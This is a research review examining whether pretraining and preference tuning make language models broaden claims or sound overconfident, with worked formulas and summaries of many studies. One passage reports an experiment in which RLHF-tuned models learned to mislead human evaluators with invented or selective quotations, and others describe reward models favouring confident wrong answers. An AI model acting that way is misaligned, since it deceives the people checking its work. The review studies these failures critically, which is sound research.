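Human votes between chatbot answers show more directly how much surface features can predict. Chen and colleagues trained a simple program on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedges, with no access to what the answers claimed. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of such votes, it predicted the preferred answer in 67 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The answers were not summaries, and voters may still have considered content, since a longer or tidier answer may also be a better one.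 But a reward model trained on votes like these could predict many of them without learning to check whether a claim matches its evidence.

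## Does pretraining teach models to broaden claims?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the wording of its training text, and scientists, journalists and press officers often state findings more broadly than the evidence allows. A base model could therefore learn to broaden claims by imitation, even though the pretraining objective doesn't inherently favor broad claims over narrow ones. Experiments on generic sentences give this idea some support, but most of them used tuned models, and none of those described here had a base model summarize a source.

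### What the next-word objective rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss. For a text of *N* words, the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each word:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *w*ᵢ is the word in position *i*. A word adds nothing to the loss if the model predicted it with certainty, and a lot if the model gave it a low probability. When the text is a summary that comes after its source, the source affects the loss only as part of the preceding words. The formula has no separate term for whether the summary agrees with the source, and it gives every word the same weight.

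Suppose a 60-word summary in the training text says that weekly dulaglutide "was" superior to placebo, and the model gives "was" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), instead of −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The difference of 0.47 nats averages about 0.008 per word over the summary. The loss would rise by the same amount if the model gave "improved" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8 because "enhanced" was also likely, even though choosing between those two words doesn't change the claim.

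Under the rules that Peters and Chin-Yee used, the word "was" can determine whether a summary counts as generalized. Tense is a weak sign of scope, but a real qualifier can also depend on a single word. Whether a summary keeps "through 26 weeks" depends mostly on whether the model writes "through" or a full stop after "placebo". Once it has written "through", it can easily copy the rest from the source. That one prediction has very little effect on the average loss.

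The model can still learn the word despite its small effect on the average, because training corrects the prediction of every word and the model meets a vast number of similar sentences. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so a model that is more careful than the writers it learned from has a higher loss. If writers of a certain kind of summary keep the time limit 80 per cent of the time, the best probability for "through" is 0.8. A model that gave it 0.99 would do slightly better on the summaries that keep the limit and far worse on those that drop it, and its average loss at that point would rise from 0.50 to 0.93 nats.

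The same property is also the best reply to anyone who blames next-word prediction itself. Where summaries in the training text keep their qualifiers, the objective rewards a model for keeping them too. A large model can also learn that digests for specialists usually give the dose while headlines leave it out, and use the preceding text to work out which kind of document it is continuing. What pretraining teaches about scope thus depends on the training text. (Kalai and colleagues have given a statistical account of how this objective leads to false statements, but a false statement and a broadened one are different errors.)

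### Broad claims in scientific papers

Scientists often generalize from a sample to a larger population. *Generalization bias in science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) draws on findings from across the cognitive sciences to argue that they do this automatically and often unintentionally, without first weighing whether the data justify it. If so, unjustified generalizations will often be worded just like justified ones, because the writer didn't notice the difference. A model that learns from the wording alone would then have little to help it tell them apart.

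In their later study of how readers interpret generics, Peters and colleagues cite several analyses of published papers, including a 2019 analysis by DeJesus and colleagues. The analyses found that many scientists described their results in generics even when their samples were small and unrepresentative. In the review of medical studies reported in Stuff, over half did so.

To learn to broaden claims, a model needs text in which a narrow claim is followed by a broader version of it, and a broad claim alone isn't enough. Scientific papers contain this sequence when researchers conclude with a stronger claim than their discussion supports. Because the conclusion comes after the methods, results and discussion, the model learns to write a stronger claim after reading a weaker one. The abstract doesn't teach this because it comes before the rest of the paper, so a model that reads from start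 to finish learns to predict the paper from its abstract rather than the reverse.

There is some evidence that pretraining teaches models to overstate claims, at least in how certain they sound. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate how strongly papers state their main claim in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. For six of the eight journals, the average rating was lowest for the discussion. The exceptions were the humanities and social sciences journals, where all three sections got similar ratings. The study's main concern is the risk that copyright and paywalls restrict models to abstracts, leaving out the more cautious discussions.

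The study did not test whether a model trained only on abstracts becomes overconfident. GPT-OSS also rated all three sections in one response with the whole article available, unlike a model that learns from abstracts alone. The analysis included only articles with ratings for all three sections, which made up 16 to 59 per cent of each journal's sample.

### News reports and reference summaries

Journalists and social media users broaden findings more clearly. In Wührl and colleagues' comparison, about two-thirds of the findings reported on Twitter were broader than in the paper. Sumner and colleagues studied several kinds of exaggeration in press releases and health news, but only the application of animal results to people is plainly a change of scope. A rate that combined them all would therefore overstate how much models learn about broadening from press releases.

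A news story usually appears in the training text without the paper it describes. A model can learn the style of health news from such stories, including the omission of doses and time limits, but not how a story differs from its paper. That style could still affect a summary if the request resembles the start of an article for general readers, because the most probable continuation may then be written like such an article.

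Imitation of popular writing would also explain the results on medical abstracts better than imitation of the abstracts. Most of the medical abstracts in the 2025 study had restricted conclusions, so models that imitated them would have used the past tense most of the time. But later training could also have led the models to broaden claims, so the results don't show that they learned to do this from news.

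Documents paired with human summaries come closer to teaching the task itself, since each summary follows its source. But these summaries can also be unfaithful. A model that imitates the BBC opening sentences that Maynez and colleagues examined in 2020 learns to add unsupported material, as LLaMA 3.3 did when it called dulaglutide "safe". This doesn't directly teach it to leave out a comparator or a time limit. Developers mainly use such pairs after pretraining, when they train a model to follow instructions, so any harm from them may come from that stage.

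Some recent reference summaries were written by language models. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, collected 44,946 papers from four machine learning conferences, with summaries of different lengths. For about a third of the papers, they extracted the paper's own list of main contributions. For the rest, a small model wrote the list from the abstract and introduction. Two people checked 223 of the model-written contributions, from 50 papers, against the papers. On average, they judged 91.7 per cent fully supported and the rest partly supported. About a third of the 50 papers had at least one contribution that was only partly supported.

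These are much better references than the BBC sentences. Jang and colleagues suggest using the collection as training data for summarizing specialist text, but models trained on the model-written lists could pick up their slight tendency to overstate.

They also checked automatically whether summaries that the same model had written at different lengths were consistent. The one-sentence version contradicted the abstract in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. In a second group, 4.5 to 10.2 per cent of cases depending on the model, the abstract neither implied nor contradicted the one-sentence version. Jang and colleagues take the low contradiction rate as a sign that users can trust the short versions. But a broadened claim seldom contradicts the narrower one, so most overgeneralizations would fall in the second group, along with unrelated additions.

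### Fewer hedges since ChatGPT

Newer models may be learning to sound more certain from recent papers. Jang and colleagues compared papers submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell 22.8 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Abstracts averaged 177 words, so hedges went from roughly one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

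Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms would have increased assertive words as well as reduced hedges. They say the selective loss of hedges is consistent with language models removing signs of caution when researchers use them to write and edit. Hedging fell by 31.1 per cent at NeurIPS and 20.7 per cent at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from both periods, so the addition of new conferences to the later period does not fully explain the drop.

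The timing alone doesn't establish the cause. The study doesn't identify which papers researchers wrote with a language model, so it can't compare assisted papers with unassisted ones from the same year. It also divides the papers at a single date, although researchers adopted language models gradually, and it doesn't adjust for changes in subject. A field that reports more benchmark scores and fewer theoretical arguments might need fewer hedges even if no one used a language model.

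Hedging may also have been falling before ChatGPT. *Will AI be overconfident* cites a 2023 study by Yao and colleagues of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science*, which found that hedges became less common between 1997 and 2021. *Science* is a different journal, however, and covers many fields.

The size of the drop is hard to explain by model use alone. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified about 22.5 per cent of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If the same share applied to the later papers in this collection, and researchers hedged as much as before in the rest, the modified abstracts would have had to contain no hedges at all to bring the average down to 1.45. Machine learning researchers may well use models more than other computer scientists, and light editing could remove hedges without counting as substantial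 modification. If these possibilities don't account for the difference, something else must have contributed to the fall.

The contrast with assertive words also depends on the word lists. "Reveals" is on neither list, but the phrase "analysis reveals that" became 3.8 times as common in the later abstracts, after adjusting for the number of papers. Replacing "our analysis suggests that" with "our analysis reveals that" makes the claim more certain, but it is counted only as one fewer hedge.

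Even if language models caused the entire drop in hedging, that would explain little about the summaries in the 2025 study. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 were already in wide use by January 2024, so few of these later papers could have been in their training data. Removing hedges also makes a claim sound more certain without broadening its scope.

### Do base models read generics as universal claims?

People sometimes accept "all ducks lay eggs" as true, although they know that male ducks don't. Psychologists call this the generic overgeneralization effect, in which people treat a universal statement as if it were the corresponding generic, "ducks lay eggs". In a 2011 study by Leslie and colleagues, people accepted the universal statement in about half of trials, and in almost 20 per cent even when they had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs. A model that learns from human writing might acquire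 the same tendency.

Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for overgeneralization in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in a blank using the words on both sides. They first trained both models further on generic sentences about animals, then put a blank before sentences such as "lions have manes" and examined the most probable words. BERT's top five for that sentence were "all", "most", "some", "every" and "many". The overall test score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct word, so it is 1 if a quantifier always ranks first. The two models scored between 0.33 and 0.43. After more training on facts about animals, they scored between 0.14 and 0.15, which Ralethe and Buys interpret as less overgeneralization.

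The scoring makes this hard to accept. Ralethe and Buys counted "some", "few", "many" and "most" as universal quantifiers, even though "some lions have manes" is true. They also made many of the test sentences by deleting "all", "every", "most" or "many" from quantified ones, so a model that put the word back may have restored the original sentence. A lower score doesn't guarantee better knowledge either. After the additional training, BERT's first choice for the lion sentence was "mountain", which makes the sentence false because mountain lions have no manes.

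Cilleruelo and colleagues ran a better test on three Mistral base models, which generate text from left to right. They put "all", "most" or "some" in front of a generic and calculated the next-word loss on the words after the verb, such as "stripes" in "all tigers have stripes". A lower loss means a better prediction, so they took the quantifier with the lowest loss as the one the generic implied. "All" and "most" each had the lowest loss for about 40 per cent of the generics collected from real texts, and "some" for about 18 per cent.

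This shows that base models often give a generic's wording the highest probability when it follows "all", but not how often they are wrong, because many generics are true of every member of the category, such as "unicellular organisms have just one cell". Cilleruelo and colleagues suspect that the high share for "all" partly reflects the human tendency to overgeneralize, but say they would need more detailed labels to confirm it.

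The measure is also noisy. When "no quantifier" was one of four options, the smallest model picked it for only 34 per cent of sentences that were originally generic, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With 128 tokens (words or word fragments) of preceding text, the figure rose to 45 per cent.

### What do tuned models add?

Studies of tuned models can use direct questions, which base models often answer poorly. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, asked four models for the five best quantifiers to put before each of 10,488 generics about animals. They counted only "all" and "every" as overgeneralizations, which avoids the problem with "some". In a second test, they asked separately whether a universal statement and an exception to it were true. The share of generics that produced an overgeneralization ranged from under 10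 per cent to over 90 per cent, depending on the model and the test.

Asking for five quantifiers probably inflated the higher rates, because a model that ranked "most" first and "all" fifth still counted as overgeneralizing. With separate questions, the GPT models rejected the universal statement and accepted the exception for about 71 per cent of generics. Llama 2 did so for 26 per cent, though many of its other answers rejected both statements or weren't a clear yes or no.

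Mentioning an exception in the request for quantifiers, such as penguins for "birds can fly", made GPT-4 less likely to produce "all" or "every", but made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more likely to. GPT-4 also generated many precise limits of its own, including "only female" and "only fertile", so it could produce a suitable qualifier when the task called for one.

Allaway and colleagues then tested whether models apply generics to new cases. They gave three models premises such as "sheep have horns" and "a Yeb is a sheep", and asked whether it logically followed that a Yeb has horns. The models accepted such inferences in 89 to 99 per cent of cases, although some sheep have no horns. When the premises also described sheep without horns, the rate fell to 27 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 36 per cent for GPT-3, but only to 85 per cent for GPT-4.

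These tests measure how a model interprets a generic it has been given. When a model overgeneralizes in a summary, it instead reads a limited finding and writes a generic. A model could apply "sheep have horns" to every sheep and still report accurately that forty sheep in one flock had horns. The results are more relevant to later steps, such as when a model uses its own broad summary to answer a question about a particular patient.

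Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, come closer to explaining why a model might find a generic acceptable in the first place. They started from an equation that earlier researchers had fitted to human judgements of sentences such as "mosquitoes carry malaria":

*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

*A* is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to +3. *P* is how common they think the property is within the category, from 0 to 100, and *C* is how strongly the property identifies the category, from −3 to +3. If *P* is only 10 but *C* is 2, *A* is 0.71, so people would tend to accept the generic. If *P* is still 10 but *C* is 0, *A* is −1.41, so they would tend to reject it. This is how people can accept that mosquitoes carry malaria even though very few do.

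Twelve tuned models combined the two factors in much the same way, though less clearly. But their responses depended most on whether they judged the statement to be factually true. If the same holds when a model writes a summary, it could help explain sentences like the one about dulaglutide. "Effective and safe" is arguably true of the drug, and a model that accepts a generic because it is true has not checked whether the source supports it. This is conjecture, because Abassy and colleagues gave the models no source text and the sentences were mostly about everyday categories.

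The models also rejected some statements as too broad. When Abassy and colleagues asked the smaller models to explain their reasoning, explanations that ended in rejection often described the statement as inaccurate or as applying to more members than it should.

### How much of the evidence comes from base models?

| Study | Models | Tuned to follow instructions or preferences? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
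| Ralethe and Buys | BERT, RoBERTa | No, but trained further on generics | Fill in the word before a generic |
| Cilleruelo and colleagues | Three Mistral models | No, except in one comparison | Predict the end of a sentence after "all", "most" or "some" |
| Allaway and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 | Yes | Suggest quantifiers and judge statements and inferences |
| Abassy and colleagues | Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | Rate generics |

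Allaway and colleagues describe their GPT-3 as a model trained to predict text, but they used text-davinci-003, a version OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. All their results therefore reflect both pretraining and later training.

The one direct comparison of a base model with its tuned version suggests that tuning can make a model read generics more narrowly. Cilleruelo and colleagues tested both versions of Mistral 7B on negative stereotypes about real and invented groups. For real groups, the base model usually chose "all" as the best fit, while the tuned model chose it less often and "some" more often. For invented groups, such as "craguils", the tuned model still chose "all" in a large share of cases. Developers often try to reduce social bias during tuning, and the improvement may have been limited to groups the training covered. They have less reason to correct broad claims about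 drugs, so the result may not apply to medical summaries.

The claim that pretraining causes overgeneralization in summaries rests mostly on inference. The training text contains many broad claims, and base models readily treat generic statements as covering all or most of a category, but neither fact shows that a base model would drop limits stated in a source.

The 2025 temperature result is compatible with the idea that pretraining teaches models to broaden claims. If a minority of comparable summaries in the training text leave out a time limit, a model that has learned how often this happens will sometimes leave it out at a temperature of 0.7 but not at 0. But the models in that experiment were tuned, and tuning could have produced the same probabilities.

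## Does preference tuning reward confident wording?

Preference tuning pushes a model towards the answers that raters like, so even a slight preference for confident or sweeping wording could become a strong tendency in the model. Reward models, including one that led a ranking in 2026, tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and people overlook more errors when a text sounds assertive. But this evidence concerns certainty, and none of the experiments described here tested whether raters or reward models prefer claims that omit the original population, dose or time limit.

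### From comparisons to a tuned model

A reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. To connect its scores with those choices, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which *RewardUQ* (2026) treats as the standard assumption in the field. For a request *x* and two answers *y* and *y*′, it gives the probability that a rater prefers *y*:

P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′)]))

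Here *r* is the reward model's score, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring one 62 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

If the summaries that raters like are easy to read and also omit time limits on their claims, a reward model can fit the data by rewarding readability, the missing limits or both. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same set of preferences, and that a larger sample doesn't remove the ambiguity.

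During tuning towards high scores, the chatbot's model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize

*J*(π) = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, π stands for the tuned model's probabilities and π₀ for the starting model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, taken over the answers the tuned model writes. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets how much that divergence costs. The best possible result has a simple form:

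π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

An invented example shows how much preference tuning can broaden summaries. Suppose a starting model summarizes the dulaglutide trial in one of two ways. In 20 per cent of summaries, it writes "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes". In the other 80 per cent, it includes the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week timeframe. The reward model scores the broader version 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of the broader version by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. This raises the odds from 1:4 to about 37:1, so the broader version now makes up 97 per cent of summaries.

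The table repeats the calculation for other reward gaps, with the same β and the same starting odds.

| Reward gap in favour of the broader wording | Raters who would choose it | Odds after tuning | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.7 to 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 37 to 1 | 97% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 1 to 594 | 0.2% |

A preference of 52 per cent to 48, which would barely show up in a survey of raters, doubles the frequency of the broader wording. The method itself is not biased toward either wording. If raters slightly preferred summaries with limits on scope, the same procedure would nearly eliminate the broad summary, as the last row shows.

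Real training stops well before this optimum, and the numbers depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues note, so a gap of 0.5 means little unless we know β.

The row for a gap of 0.1 best fits the 2025 temperature result, which suggested that the broad wording was not usually the models' most likely wording. The comparison is loose because models generate one word at a time, while the formula applies to whole answers.

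### How reward models score hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. The model scored replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening such as "I think it's", with no city after it, so the scores reflected the wording alone. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings with a strengthener, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", averaged 0.82, and openings with a hedge averaged −1.86.

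The reward model scored plain statements much higher than emphatic ones, and it scored hedged statements lowest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99 times in 100.

The raters' actual choices were much less lopsided than the reward model's scores. Zhou and colleagues searched the four preference datasets behind this model for hedges and strengtheners. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts about 9 per cent less often than plain ones and 8 per cent less often than strengthened ones. They chose plain texts over strengthened ones slightly more often. The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' mild dislike of hedges, or its scores may be unreliable for a bare "I think it's" because that doesn't resemble a normal answer. One of the four datasets compares summaries, but the rates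 pool all four, so they don't show how raters treated hedges in summaries.

Even a mild preference for plain statements can make a model sound more certain, because readers take plain statements as confident. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the openings of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capitals and decided whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90 per cent of the time after a strengthener such as "I'm certain", and nearly as often after a plain opening. After a hedge such as "I think", they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time.

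The same study compared models at different stages of training, using prompts that asked for an answer and a statement of certainty. The untuned GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 models used more hedges than strengtheners, as did a GPT-3 version that OpenAI had instruction-tuned only on example answers. After RLHF, the models used more strengtheners than hedges. This suggests that the shift came from preference tuning rather than instruction tuning, at least for GPT-3.

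Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied certainty expressed as a number instead of in words. They took pairs of answers with known human preferences, told the reward model that each answer should end with a confidence score from 0 to 10, and attached random scores. When they gave one copy of an answer a score of 7 to 10 and an identical copy a score of 0 to 3, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even for answers that people had rejected.

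Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence on multiple-choice questions. Two models with instruction tuning but no preference tuning gave ratings across much of the scale, while their preference-tuned counterparts gave ratings clustered near the top. The pattern doesn't depend on one training algorithm, since one of the preference-tuned models learned from a reward model and the other learned by direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

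Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. They used questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a good reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

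All five significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Hedging a correct answer makes it less useful, so a small penalty would be reasonable. But Fein and colleagues found that the penalty was often large enough for a wrong answer to be preferred to the correct one, and that it also applied where the hedge was appropriate.

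These results are weak evidence about how reward models treat scope. "I'm not entirely sure" describes the writer's knowledge, whereas "through 26 weeks" reports a fact about a trial. A reward model could score the first phrase down and the second up because it adds useful detail. It could also penalize both, because cautious writers often use hedges and scope qualifiers in the same sentence and a reward model may not separate them. Researchers would have to compare claims that differ only in a scope qualifier to find out, but the tests by Zhou, Leng and Fein and their colleagues all varied expressions of certainty.

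### What raters overlook

Raters could also affect scope by failing to notice broad claims, even if they don't prefer them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what raters notice in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall mark from 1 to 5. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. One of these, "inconsistency", meant misrepresenting information in the request, so an inconsistent summary is one that misrepresents its source.

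Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall mark. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while inconsistency and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such marks would learn to penalize unfaithful summaries, but only weakly.

In a further experiment, they gave the model hidden instructions about tone. Some told it to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, and others to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers checked the texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of texts in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

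| Tone | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

As the tone became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked 300 texts for each kind of error, or about 60 for each of the five styles, so the difference between 14.6 and 19.3 per cent comes down to a few texts. They also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The drop in errors reported by the crowdworkers is based on many more texts.

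Hosking and colleagues' study is the most relevant rater study for overgeneralization, because some of its texts were summaries and broadening a claim is one way to misrepresent a source. If raters overlook misrepresentation in assertive summaries, their choices do little to train a reward model to penalize it. If a model had learned to broaden claims in pretraining, preference tuning would then leave that tendency in place. But the study didn't divide the inconsistencies into types, so we don't know what share were broadened claims.

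Hosking and colleagues also found that texts rated as more assertive were rated higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. It isn't clear which caused which, since a good answer may simply sound more assured. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had tuned with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models, while Cohere's commercial model Command 52B was less assertive. The two models differ in many ways besides their tuning, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary.

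A stronger test measures the same model before and after tuning. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers tuned this model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on general votes between chatbot answers. They also tuned a model for writing programs, using a simple reward that imitated how people check code.

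People then judged the answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. For the questions about passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer, with the passage in view. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Tuning barely changed how often the models were right, but it greatly changed the evaluators' judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
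|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, imitation of human checks | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The final column uses only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions they missed. The evaluators also spent at least as much effort on the tuned models' answers as on the others. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The faulty reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

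The evaluators made errors even with the source in view, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too much to read in three minutes. Abstracts are far shorter, and a rater could compare a summary with one in a minute or two, so raters would probably make fewer errors on that task than this study found. The study's error rates may be closer to the truth for full-length articles.

Tuning also made the models' arguments for wrong answers more consistent. Before tuning, the models often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they used invented or selected quotations that looked convincing. Coherence is part of fluency, so this experiment is direct evidence that preference tuning can make a text more fluent without making it more accurate. It doesn't show that the models broadened any claims in the passages, and the models in both studies are several generations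 old.

### Right-or-wrong grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes another argument about incentives, based on tests of knowledge rather than raters' tastes. It compares models to students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A student who is 30 per cent sure of an answer should still guess, because a guess is worth 0.3 points on average and a blank is worth nothing. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 30 points and make about 70 false statements, while one that always said "I don't know" would make no false statements but score zero.

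Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests of language models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit. Developers who choose models and training methods by these scores will therefore favour models that guess.

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80 per cent the average is +0.2, so it should answer.

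*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies the same idea to training. Its reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50 per cent when λ is 1 and about 99 per cent when λ is 100, a value the paper suggests for medical diagnosis.

The argument explains why a model might invent a birthday, but it fits overgeneralized summaries poorly. When a summary of the dulaglutide trial leaves out the time limit, the model could have copied it from the abstract. It didn't need to guess how long the trial lasted, and saying "I don't know" wouldn't have improved the summary.

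Right-or-wrong grading may encourage models to be specific, which is the opposite of overgeneralizing. An answer to a question about a date earns a point only if it is specific, and Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific too, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". A model that had learned this habit would be more likely to supply a dose or a duration than to leave it out, so this kind of grading explains invented numbers in summaries better than missing ones.

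Kalai and colleagues include errors that contradict the prompt in their theory. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the question. They attribute this mainly to limits of the model, which processes text in fragments rather than letters. A related model that reasons step by step answered correctly. Models can therefore misreport text in the prompt, but in this example the cause was a lack of ability.

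### Tuning without added confidence

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes the strongest case against preference tuning. He argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF, because the reward depends on users' satisfaction and truth has no influence on it. His essay is a philosophical argument with a few example conversations but no measurements. The claim that truth has no influence goes too far, since factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the marks in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF and related methods have reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

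Preference tuning doesn't always raise stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, four times with the Skywork reward model, which Fein and colleagues had found to be biased against hedges. With the reward unmodified, the tuned model's stated confidence and accuracy did not change. Confidence rose only when the researchers added a penalty for long answers, so the rise is better attributed to pressure for brevity.

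This result weakens the argument that a biased reward model makes a chatbot overconfident. A bias toward confident wording can affect the chatbot only if its answers vary in confidence during training and nothing else in the score outweighs that difference. But Meta had already tuned the starting model, so the model may have gained most of its confidence before the experiment. A run starting from a base model would be more informative.

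The older evidence also has exceptions, so tuning evidently doesn't push every model in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models for expressions of certainty, and six produced significantly more strengtheners than hedges. The smallest LLaMA 2 chat model and Claude Instant produced more hedges, although both were tuned chatbots.

Developers can also change what the reward favours. Leng and colleagues tried two methods. In one, they trained the reward model further on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it preferred high confidence on answers people had chosen and low confidence on answers people had rejected. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores during tuning:

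*r* = *r̂* + 2 × (*r̂* − *r̄*) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *r̂* is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores one point below average loses 0.8. With a stated confidence of 0.1, an answer one point below average gains 0.8, so the model is rewarded for admitting doubt about a poor answer.

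Both methods brought stated confidence closer to accuracy than standard tuning did across two model families and six sets of questions, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On one set of school math problems, retraining the reward model cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Standard tuning had widened the gap. Learning from preferences therefore does not inevitably cause overconfidence.

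Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They averaged each model's hidden states separately for hedged and direct answers, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that component from the hidden states before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, every reward model scored direct answers higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where it couldn't. The correction did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench2.

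Such corrections would not restore a missing time limit. Under the rule used by Leng and colleagues, a summary that calls dulaglutide effective in general could earn a high reward with an accurate confidence score, because the rule compares that score with the reward model's rating of the summary and does not check the summary against the source.

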